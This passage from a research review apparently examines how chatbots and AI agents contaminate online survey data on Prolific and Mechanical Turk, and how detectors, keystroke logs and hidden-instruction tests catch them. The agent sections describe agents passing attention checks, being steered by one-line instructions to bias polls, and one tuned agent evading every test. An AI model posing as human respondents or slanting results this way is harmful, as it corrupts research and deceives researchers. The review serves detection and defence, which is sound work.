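The histories cover only ChatGPT, and 76.5 percent of the 408 workers said they used another AI service more than once a month. The histories presumably also omit conversations that workers had deleted. If workers used other chatbots in studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the true rate would be 2 percent. However, the sample included only weekly ChatGPT users, which raises the figure. If people who use ChatGPT less often never consulted it during studies, the rate for Prolific as a whole would be closer to 0.6 percent.

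A more serious worry is that people who cheat with ChatGPT may be the least willing to share their chat histories. Of the about 2,900 people who qualified for the earlier project, only 767 completed it and handed theirs over. Sehgal and colleagues compared the workers who later shared their Prolific records with those who refused, and found the two groups used ChatGPT about equally often. They had no such comparison for the people who never donated a chat history.

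The rate could also be misleading for an ordinary survey. The 712,930 submissions include studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of early, so they had little to ask ChatGPT about. The 7,100 assisted submissions include any in which the researcher had allowed or required AI. The histories show only what ChatGPT wrote, and a worker may have read its suggestion but given a different answer. All the data come from Prolific, which checks its participants more carefully than most platforms do.

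### Why the estimates differ

Three further studies help explain the range. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) used keystroke records to estimate language model use at about 9 percent on Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave one short survey on two platforms and flagged 8 percent of respondents on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used language models to judge whether open-ended answers from seven older surveys were AI-written.

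| Study | Platform and task | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summarising | Trained classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific, summarising | Trained classifier | 28–35% of summaries |
| Same, version with no request or obstacle | Prolific, summarising | Workers' admissions | 16% of workers |
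| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, published 2025 | Prolific, open-ended questions | Self-report of any use | 34% of workers |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2023–2024 | Prolific, open-ended questions | GPT-3.5 as detector | 18% of answers |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2023–2024 | Mechanical Turk, open-ended questions | GPT-3.5 as detector | 25% and 49% of answers |
| Asher and colleagues, mid-2025 | Prolific, three studies | Keystrokes | 9% of participants |
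| Xu and Malkin, mid-2025 | Prolific, short survey | Pasting and admissions | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin, mid-2025 | Mechanical Turk, short survey | Pasting and admissions | 84% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues, July 2026 | Prolific, any study | Direct question, list experiment | 11% and 14% of workers, ever |
| Sehgal and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Prolific, any study | Linked chat histories | 68% of workers, ever |
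| Sehgal and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Prolific, any study | Linked chat histories | 1% of submissions |

Much of the spread comes from counting people in some studies and pieces of work in others. Researchers' own experience can mislead in the same way. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 said they had seen model-written answers. A researcher who has collected 1,000 submissions would expect about ten assisted ones even at a rate of 1 percent, so 44 percent reveals very little about how common they are. (Nine of the 155 people who took this survey about AI use admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.)

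The task explains much of the remaining difference between estimates. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for a model, whereas ticking a box on a scale is usually quicker than asking a chatbot for the answer. Estimates of a third for summaries and 1 percent for all submissions can therefore both be right. Suppose 2 percent of submissions involve writing as laborious as a medical summary, and workers use a model on a third of those but on only one in 300 of the others. The overall rate would then be about 1 percent.

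The platform matters at least as much. Xu and Malkin used the same survey, payment and entry requirements on both sites, yet 8 percent of workers on Prolific reported using AI, compared with 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. Differences in the task cannot explain a gap this large. Some of the Mechanical Turk figure may come from careless workers who said yes to the question about AI use without reading it. Even so, a low estimate from Prolific does not show that AI use was also low on Mechanical Turk between 2023 and its closure.

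Detection methods can disagree widely about the same text. In the three surveys that Zhang, Katoh and Pei examined from after ChatGPT's release, GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 31 percent of answers as AI-written and GPT-4o flagged 56 percent. But among answers from 2021, when almost nobody could have used such a model, GPT-3.5 flagged 6 percent and GPT-4o flagged 41 percent. Correcting for these false-alarm rates, and assuming that both detectors catch every AI-written answer, gives 26 percent for GPT-3.5 and 25 percent for GPT-4o. The agreement is encouraging, but the false-alarm rate varied a good deal between surveys and may have been different in the later ones.

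Counts of pasting have a similar weakness, because people paste for many reasons. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text, which is at best an upper limit on the share who used a language model this way. Rilla and colleagues then blocked pasting and added checks for bots in the main study, where only 4.7 percent of participants tried to copy or paste.

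The 8 and 9 percent found on Prolific in 2025, which came from direct records of behaviour, are well above the 1 percent found in the chat histories. Xu and Malkin's 8 percent represents only four people out of 50, but Asher and colleagues studied 928. Their method also counts people who had someone else answer for them, and it works only where respondents write text, which most submissions may not require. Some of the difference could be due to the use of other chatbots and the reluctance of heavy users to donate their histories, but nobody has measured how much.

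A researcher planning a value survey on Prolific can still use these figures as a rough guide. If 500 people rate scenarios on a scale, the researcher might expect about five to use a language model, most of them for only part of the task, based on the chat histories. If each person must also write a paragraph defending their ratings, the expected number rises to about 45, based on the keystroke estimate.

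## Detecting model-written answers

A researcher who expects 45 of 500 participants to use a language model still has to identify them. Evidence may come from the text, a record of how participants entered it, or their own admissions. The accuracy of detection is hard to measure because researchers rarely know who wrote a survey answer. Most tests therefore use text that researchers generated themselves, which may differ from what crowdworkers submit.

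### Text classifiers on long texts

Many freely available text classifiers measure how predictable each word is, since language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Other classifiers, including the commercial product Pangram, are trained on large collections of human and machine text to distinguish between the two.

The best classifiers now make very few mistakes on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested several on more than 36,000 documents averaging about 750 words, such as news articles and student essays. Pangram 4.1 caught 97 percent of the wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, did equally well and wrongly flagged one human text.

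A Pangram employee co-wrote the paper, but the research group Epoch AI also found few errors when it tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 500-word passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 4 percent. All three caught nearly all ordinary AI text but missed 10 to 18 percent of passages in which a model imitated a particular writer.

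In data on people's values, whose opinion an answer expresses matters more than who worded it. Desai and colleagues separately tested whether language models could recognise a model's ideas in stories that people had written in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 98 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72 percent and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30 percent. A one-sentence moral opinion gives a detector far less to judge than a story does.

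### Why short answers are harder

Each word gives a classifier a little evidence, and a survey answer has few words. Suppose a classifier scores every word, and machine-written words score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than human ones. Over n words, the gap between the two totals grows in proportion to n, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √n. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is therefore 0.2√n. If the researcher sets the cutoff to flag 1 percent of human texts, then

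share of machine texts caught = Φ(0.2√n − 2.33),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

| Length of text (words) | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|
| 750 | 99.9% |
| 300 | 87% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 12 | 5% |

The 0.2 is invented, and real classifiers don't treat words as independent, but the steep decline is realistic. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened student essays from about 300 words to 50, and every detector became less accurate. Short answers also give people and models less room to differ. A person and a model asked about looking through a partner's messages might both write "It's a breach of trust", and no classifier could tell from the text which of them wrote it.

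*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on answers from three real surveys that predated ChatGPT. The researchers had language models write new answers or polish the human ones. They measured accuracy as the chance that a detector scores a random AI respondent above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On newly written answers, the best detector for each survey scored 0.81 to 0.93. On polished answers, the best scored only 0.64 to 0.74, even though the researchers averaged the scores across each respondent's answers. Missing the polished answers does little harm in research on values, because the opinion is still the respondent's own.

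Wang and colleagues did not test the commercial detectors, at least one of which seems to work better on short texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared about 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words with equally short passages from four models. Among the shortest Amazon reviews, Pangram missed no more than 1.5 percent of any model's texts and wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the human ones. GPTZero missed up to 13 percent, and Originality.ai gave no score for some passages because they were too short. At these error rates, most of Pangram's flags would be mistakes in a survey where only 1 percent of answers came from a model.

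### Classifiers trained for one survey

Training a classifier on the exact question that respondents will answer can compensate for short answers. Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models* for a German survey on same-sex partnerships, which asked people to explain their views on adoption by same-sex couples. They collected human answers through Facebook and generated others with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then trained a separate classifier for each of three open questions. The classifiers identified 97 to 100 percent of the Gemini answers held back from training. Word choice, unlike length, helped distinguish the two kinds of answer. One of the stronger signs of a Gemini answer was the colloquial spelling "is" for the German "ist".

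Between 97 and 99 percent of the classifiers' flags were correct, but Gemini wrote half the test answers, a far larger share than chatbots write in most surveys. Gemini also wrote the chatbot answers used for training, following the same instructions, so the classifiers might do worse when workers use other chatbots.

NORC, an American survey organisation, makes a similar claim for a detector it trained on answers from its own panel members and several recent models. *Detecting AI Responses in Survey Data* (Sepulvado, 2025) reports precision and recall above 99 percent for the detector, compared with 50 to 75 percent accuracy for general tools. These are NORC's figures for its own product. A researcher who wants to copy the method needs answers to the same question from people known to have written them unaided, and an ordinary crowdwork sample can't guarantee that.

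### False accusations against second-language writers

Early detectors often misclassified the plain English of second-language writers as machine-written. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged 18. After the researchers used AI to improve the essays, the detectors rated them as more likely to be human-written.

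Detectors vary widely in how often they flag human writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) applied 13 freely available detectors to academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25 percent, and a widely used classifier called RoBERTa flagged 93 percent. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so these figures don't measure bias against second-language writers. RoBERTa is a poor detector in general, since Jabarian and Imas found that it flagged 95 percent of their human passages at an ordinary cutoff.

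Park and colleagues also tested versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had edited professionally. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25 to 32 percent but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17 to 8 percent. Since people had written both versions, the detectors were reacting to style.

Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Nearly every survey answer is that short. Error rates measured on tidy test collections may also be too low. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open version of Pangram with cutoffs meant to flag 1 percent of human text. The detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages in a control sample and 28.5 percent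 of bilingual ones, though some of those pages may have contained machine text. In a value dataset covering many countries, such errors would remove answers from some nationalities more often than others.

### Human readers

Researchers usually suspect that a model wrote an answer because of how the answer reads. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed model-written answers. Of those researchers, 64 percent mentioned an AI-like style and 43 percent mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic. Fourteen percent kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

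Most people are bad at recognizing model-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly better than chance. This standard was strict, because the review based its margins of error on the number of readers, even when each reader judged many texts. In one study, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI-written passages and 64 percent of human ones. *Text editions* (Lancaster University, 2026) describes a public test with short reviews, on which people averaged 65 percent over 7,066 attempts.

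Experience with language models seems to help people detect model-written text more than training does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent, and a study in which people who used models daily for writing were highly accurate. Those people judged non-fiction prose, which gave them more evidence than a sentence or two would.

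Readers and software often disagree about whether a survey answer is legitimate. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) describes a dataset of 145 answers in which the researchers found 29 suspicious, while their detector was certain about only 13. In another dataset, the detector flagged ten answers that the researchers considered legitimate. It couldn't score 67 answers, and the researchers had judged all but two of those legitimate. Without knowing who wrote the answers, nobody can say whether the readers or the detector made more mistakes.

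### Records of pasting and typing

A survey page can record when a participant copies, pastes or presses a key. These records show how the participant entered an answer, so they work on short answers and don't depend on the quality of the participant's English.

In the pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted. That figure is only an upper limit on this kind of model use, because it would also include anyone who copied the question into a translation tool or moved their own draft from a word processor. A model had plainly written some of the answers, such as abstract summaries of all the preceding instructions. Rilla and colleagues at one point describe "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but the recorded copying and pasting cannot establish that.

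The absence of pasting doesn't prove that an answer is genuine either. In the main study that followed, a few participants passed every check, including the one for pasting, but submitted identical nonsense.

Asher and colleagues reduced false alarms by comparing each participant's keystrokes with the finished answer. Their tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged participant could have typed the answer. About 9 percent of the 928 Prolific participants submitted text that they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter this, though some of it may have come from their own notes.

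These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others on the studies' tasks, so a researcher who screened people by performance would have kept them. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and their answers to questionnaire scales were less consistent.

In simulations, this amount of undetected cheating reduced the measured effect of an experiment by 10 percent and increased the sample needed to detect it by up to 30 percent. The effect would shrink by about that much if the experiment had no effect on 9 percent of participants. The necessary sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a 10 percent loss requires 1/0.9², or about 1.23 times as many people. Less consistent answers would add noise, which could account for the rest of the increase.

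### Several methods on one survey

Xu and Malkin tried most of these methods on the same answers. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and privacy that mixed multiple-choice and open questions. They ran it under five conditions.

| Condition | Platform | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
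| Request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | rule not usable |

Xu and Malkin's copy-paste rule flagged participants who copied text from the survey and also pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. It also flagged those who pasted something for every open question or whose pasted text included a phrase from a chatbot's menus. Xu and Malkin then added anyone who admitted using AI. The rule is stricter than counting everyone who pasted. About 61 participants in the first four conditions copied or pasted at least once, and the published figures imply that the rule flagged 44 of them.

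Asking workers whether they had used AI identified very few whom the rule had missed. All 150 Prolific participants denied using it, including the five whom the rule had caught. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 workers in the ordinary survey said they had used it, but the rule had already caught 17 of them. Careless "yes" answers therefore explain very little of the 83.7 percent.

Two raters also read the answers and judged how likely each participant was to have used a model. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eighty percent of the participants they suspected had also been flagged, either for pasting or because they admitted using a model. The raters judged 11 flagged participants to be genuine and suspected six who had not been flagged.

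Questions that people and models tend to answer differently provided another clue. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other 153 did. The others more often chose a relative, a friend or a performer. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80 percent of flagged participants said "sphere" or "spherical", while 69 percent of the others said "round" or "circle".

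These questions work better as supporting evidence than as a screen. Choosing a scientist was a strong sign of model use, but 30 of the 46 flagged participants did not choose one, and a new model may name different guests. Somebody also has to read and sort the answers. *Creating a Bot-tleneck for Malicious AI* (Rodriguez and Oppenheimer, 2023) describes open questions about images and causes as the most effective way to find bots, but describes the hand-coding as slow and labour-intensive.

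Page exits and completion times were less useful. Participants who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open questions were more likely to be using a model. Flagging them classified 80 percent of people correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 77 percent. Flagged participants took a median of ten minutes and the others six, but the difference was not statistically significant.

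All these comparisons lack a ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who had used a model. The 80 percent overlap between the raters and the other flags measures agreement between imperfect methods, which can make the same mistakes. Xu and Malkin tried to obtain a ground truth in a pilot study by assigning 88 students to work with or without a model, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for the pilot to provide one.

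Any difference between flagged participants and the others could also be a difference between platforms, because 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, compared with only eight of the other 153. For example, only 67 percent of flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others. The leading chatbots all got it right, so many flagged participants had probably answered it themselves without much care. Asher and colleagues found less consistent questionnaire answers, which supports this explanation because all their participants came from Prolific.

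Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. Twenty-nine percent of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5 percent still used a model, though they had to judge this by hand because their usual rule no longer worked. Asking participants not to use AI seemed more promising, but the fall from 8 percent to zero could easily be due to chance.

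### The gap for ratings

Most of these methods need free text, but value benchmarks mostly collect ratings and other bounded responses. When a worker ticks the option that a chatbot recommends, these methods have no text to examine. Prolific's own checks miss this too, because a person is still ticking the answers. In a study that Prolific funded, its check for automated completion recognised all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*.

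A single tick contains very little information about who chose it. In the example from the start, 60 percent of people and 80 percent of the model's answers called it wrong to look through a partner's messages. If one answer in ten comes from the model, the chance that a particular "wrong" does is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.13.

Seeing the answer raises the researcher's suspicion only from 10 to 13 percent.

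An open-ended question can identify some people who paste text, but it doesn't show whether they or a model chose their ratings. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged participants differed from the others on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. They were more comfortable, for instance, with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Those answers could reflect a model's output, careless clicking or the unusual workforce on Mechanical Turk.

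A long series of ratings contains more information than a single ticked box, and Höhne and colleagues list prediction from closed questions among their next steps. In value research, however, a classifier that looks for answer patterns typical of language models would also flag people who sincerely hold the same views. Removing these people would lower the agreement between models and humans, even if every participant had answered without a language model.

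## AI agents that complete surveys on their own

AI agents can fill in ratings as well as write paragraphs, so collecting only ratings does not protect human reference data from them. Researchers broadly agree that agents can now complete an ordinary survey, but they disagree about how often this happens. On platforms other than Mechanical Turk, one study from 2026 flagged at most 1 percent of respondents as automated, while in another, 6 to 20 percent failed tests meant to detect AI.

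### Westwood's experiment

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) had an agent answer questions as 300 imaginary Americans of different ages, incomes and politics. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. Each respondent took 20 attention checks from published papers, and the agent got ten of the 6,000 trials wrong. It never claimed an impossible experience, such as a visit to the moon, so trap questions would not have caught it either. Westwood also set tasks that a language model can do but most people cannot, such as writing a program in the old computer language Fortran. The agent declined 97.7 percent of them.

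The answers were also consistent with one another, so an index of inconsistent answers would have flagged little. Respondents in the lowest income band reported an average rent of $591 a month, and those in the highest reported $2,154. Those without a high school education named 30 percent of state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5 percent for those with a postgraduate degree.

On a scale that measures sympathy with political chaos, the agent never endorsed two of the items, which Westwood attributes to the model's safety training. This matters particularly for research on values, because agents like this one would make unpopular views look rarer than they are, whereas people who say "yes" to everything make them look more common.

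A one-sentence instruction could steer the results. Without such an instruction, 86 percent of the simulated respondents named China as America's main military rival. After Westwood told the agent never to answer negatively about China, only 12 percent named it. Telling the agent to favour Republicans raised the Republican share of the 2028 presidential vote from 38 percent to 97 percent, while telling it to favour Democrats lowered that share to 1 percent. The respondents' stated party membership barely changed, so the sample would still have looked politically balanced.

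Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each, and calculated that 10 to 52 biased agents would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few would have been enough because the leads were narrow. In a poll of that size, a lead of 0.6 points is about ten people. He also notes that a manipulator would need accounts on the panel and invitations to the right surveys, and that panels recruited by random sampling of addresses are probably immune.

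Agents could bias an experiment even if nobody wanted a particular result. Westwood used an agent to repeat a study of whether people are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. In an earlier survey of real people, 50 percent supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41 percent a strike on a democracy. The agent's figures were 57 and 23 percent, and it usually guessed the researchers' hypothesis when asked. Careless respondents shrink an effect like this, but agents would enlarge it. If agents made up 5 percent of the sample, the measured gap would grow from 9 points to just over 10 (0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 34).

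To save time, Westwood collected most of these answers directly from the model, without entering them into a survey page. The 99.8 percent pass rate therefore measures the content of the answers, not whether the agent could get past checks on how a respondent types or who owns the account. Westwood did separately show that the agent could complete a survey in Qualtrics.

### The argument over contamination

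Westwood and Samuel Frederick followed this up in 2026 with a short reply to another group, describing AI contamination of surveys as "real and substantial" in the title. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting as signs of AI. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that a 4.4 percent rate of AI assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. This would require the assisted answers to differ from the rest by about 52 points (2.3 / 0.044). A gap that wide is possible on a question where models nearly always choose the same option, but it would be surprising across a whole survey.

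In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this work conflates three things: AI-assisted answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that repeatedly takes part in a managed panel with no human involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. On Prolific or CloudResearch, an agent would also need a credible account history and would have to evade checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. Litman of CloudResearch made a similar point to the Association for Psychological Science, comparing Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault.

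The distinction is sound, but an agent can contaminate human reference data without joining a panel itself. A participant who has passed every identity check can give the survey link to an agent, and the account's history will still be genuine. People also sell and rent out accounts, as Moss and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk. The panels' defences matter most for limiting scale, because they make it hard for one person to run hundreds of accounts.

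Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers, but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8 percent but not the agent's performance on a live survey page. Rothschild and colleagues are thus only partly right when they also complain that he withheld his code and that nobody can validate his central claims. Their complaint about Westwood and Frederick is more serious. They say the pair did not disclose their questions, sampling protocol or analysis. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether the reported rate reflects AI use or the method of measuring it.

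They also object that Westwood and Frederick apparently measured AI use without first trying to discourage it, although proven methods exist. They cite as an example the summarising experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, whose paper Gordon and Rothschild co-wrote. Even the most effective measures in that experiment cut model use by less than half, so much of the contamination would remain if researchers followed the advice.

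*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and Rothschild and colleagues then posted it online unchanged. They disclose that their co-author Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise the company. Litman has a commercial interest too. These interests matter more for measurements of how common agents are, because Prolific built the detector used in the most reassuring measurement. They don't weaken the distinction between the three kinds of AI use, which anyone can assess.

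### Prolific's count

Prolific paid for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Gordon. The team recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from ten platforms and ran Prolific's bot check on all of them. The check flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1 percent anywhere else. If the samples were equal in size, each had 400 people, so 1 percent is four people, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.5 percent.

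The check's perfect score in Prolific's own test came from only five agents, each of which completed a survey 25 times (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Prolific's engineers had designed one of the five to avoid detection. Because the same agents were run repeatedly, the 125 runs are closer to five observations and are weak evidence about other agents. Ordinary attention checks caught 32 percent of the same runs, mostly because Prolific's own agent kept failing them, so Westwood's 99.8 percent pass rate does not hold for every agent.

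The respondents whom the check flagged in the field gave inconsistent answers and understood the questions poorly, like old-fashioned scripted bots. The team also gave the survey to three chatbots, which did better than the human respondents on nearly every measure, according to Retraction Watch. Gordon concludes that the flagged respondents were not language model agents, and he is probably right about them. But a check that caught crude bots and missed capable agents would have produced the same pattern, so the conclusion about everyone else depends on how good the check is. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, objects that outside researchers cannot verify it.

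Among human respondents, the type of platform affected data quality several times more than agents or the use of chatbots for parts of a survey did. Direct panels, which recruit and manage their own participants as Prolific does, gave better data than hybrid platforms, which did better than survey marketplaces. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), reports that at a 90 percent quality threshold, each good respondent cost $8.26 on the direct panels and $74.43 on the marketplaces.

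The size of this gap depends heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold, because each good respondent costs the price per respondent divided by the share who qualify. A good respondent costs $8 on a panel that charges $4 and has half its people qualify, but $75 on one that charges $3 and has 4 percent qualify. If 40 percent of the cheaper panel met a laxer standard, the cost there would be $7.50. The ranking of platform types agrees with what Douglas and colleagues and Pew found, but the exact figures come from a company that runs a direct panel.

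### A count with verified humans

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, began by finding out which tests real people pass. The team, mostly from American business schools, gave a survey with 12 AI tests to 211 people in person and to several agents. Some tests were useless because nearly everyone passed, agents included. Others were misleading because more than 16 percent of the verified humans failed them. Five tests caught many agents and almost no people:

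- a record of typing, which flags unnaturally fast or even keystrokes, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting
- a question with several parts that people seldom get right but models do
- two hidden instructions, in text that software can read but people cannot see, to give an unlikely answer
- reCAPTCHA, Google's automatic score of how human a visitor seems.

Zhang and colleagues counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as potential AI.

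| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test (%) | Failed any of the five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified humans, in person | 211 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0 | 41.0 |

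Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the verified humans, but the other six did.

The tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, and six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. They caught only two thirds of the runs in which a person helped ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. The tests never caught one agent, whose designer knew all of them and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight minutes, and each run cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1.

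The survey ended by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. People who failed the tests rated it at 2.47 on average, and people who passed rated it at 1.04. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the verified humans. After the researchers removed everyone flagged, the workers' average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. Contamination on this scale can therefore change the answer to a question about values. The higher ratings may still reflect the respondents' own opinions rather than a model's output, because people who use AI in surveys presumably find it more acceptable.

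### Why the two counts differ

Prolific's bot check tests only for automated browsers, so it does not flag a person who copies a paragraph from ChatGPT, but the typing test may flag that person for pasting. A person who looks up the answer to a hard question can also fail the knowledge test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour could have raised the rates online, where no research assistant was watching.

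Careless people can also be mistaken for AI agents. A person who clicks at random will sometimes pick the unlikely answer that a hidden instruction specifies. On Prolific, the other tests together flagged 2.5 percent of respondents, and adding a hidden instruction in a multiple-choice question raised that to 6.0 percent. Among the supervised humans, it added only half a percentage point. Some of the additional respondents flagged on Prolific may have been agents, but the typing test, which caught every commercial agent that worked alone, had not flagged them.

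Correcting for the tests' mistakes gives an estimated share of agents of (q − f) / (s − f), where q is the share of respondents flagged, s the share of agents caught and f the share of people wrongly flagged. The estimate depends heavily on f. If the tests catch all agents and wrongly flag 2.4 percent of people, as they did in person, then 3.7 percent of the Prolific sample were agents. If they wrongly flag 5 percent of people online, the figure falls to about 1 percent, in line with Prolific's own study. For the Qualtrics panel, the tests would have to wrongly flag about 19 percent of people to bring the estimate down to about 1 percent. That rate is high, but both studies found that platforms differ widely, and a panel with more careless people would also produce more false alarms.

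Vetting may explain a little more. Gordon told Retraction Watch that his study used participants with high approval ratings, which would exclude accounts recently opened to run agents.

Both studies found far higher rates on Mechanical Turk than on any other platform, but they may have counted different things even there. Xu and Malkin found no browser agents among their 250 respondents in mid-2025, including 100 from Mechanical Turk. If 11 percent of the workers there had been running agents, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some. The automated respondents that Prolific flagged may have been scripted bots, which Xu and Malkin were not looking for, or agents may have arrived in the months between the two studies. The 37 percent who failed the typing test probably include many people who pasted from a chatbot, which Xu and Malkin found was very common on the site.

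### Evidence from other surveys

The lowest estimate comes from the polling company Morning Consult. For *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?*, Martherus had an early OpenAI agent, Operator, complete a survey 100 times and noted how its answers and connections differed from people's. Only about 0.01 percent of the company's interviews over 30 days in 2025 showed any of these signs. The estimate is based on a single agent, and others may behave differently. For example, Operator ignored hidden instructions, but these worked well against the newer agents that Zhang and colleagues tested.

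*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. It too found high-quality data on some platforms but not on others.

Unlike these panels, a survey with a public link is open to anyone, which leaves it with little protection against automated or AI-written responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) describes an Australian survey on foot care that researchers advertised through clinics and social media in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. They did not establish whether agents, scripted bots or people using chatbots were responsible.

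### A test that could settle it

An independent team could get the most useful evidence by running Prolific's check and the five academic tests on the same respondents, then asking those whom only the academic tests flagged to repeat a few questions on a video call. If these people again pasted text, looked up answers or clicked carelessly, the higher estimates would mostly reflect human behaviour. Only about 12 of the 200 Prolific respondents failed the academic tests, so the team would need a sample of perhaps 2,000 to have enough people to follow up. Prolific's customers can already switch on the check in their own studies, but using it on other platforms would require the company's help.

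The team would also have to plant agents in ordinary accounts, with the platforms' permission, and count how many each method missed. Rothschild and colleagues call for this kind of test, to see whether agents can survive in a real panel. If Prolific's check caught nearly all the planted agents, its figure of 1 percent or less would be hard to dispute. If it missed half, the true share could be twice as high.

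A CloudResearch presentation posted by Quirk's (2026), a market research publisher, describes a contest for AI agents and the tools that detect them. Competitors submit agents and detection tools, and judges at MIT score the tools on 500 real people and 500 runs of each agent without revealing which is which. Flagging a real person counts as heavily as missing an agent. The contest would show which detectors work but not how many agents are taking surveys.

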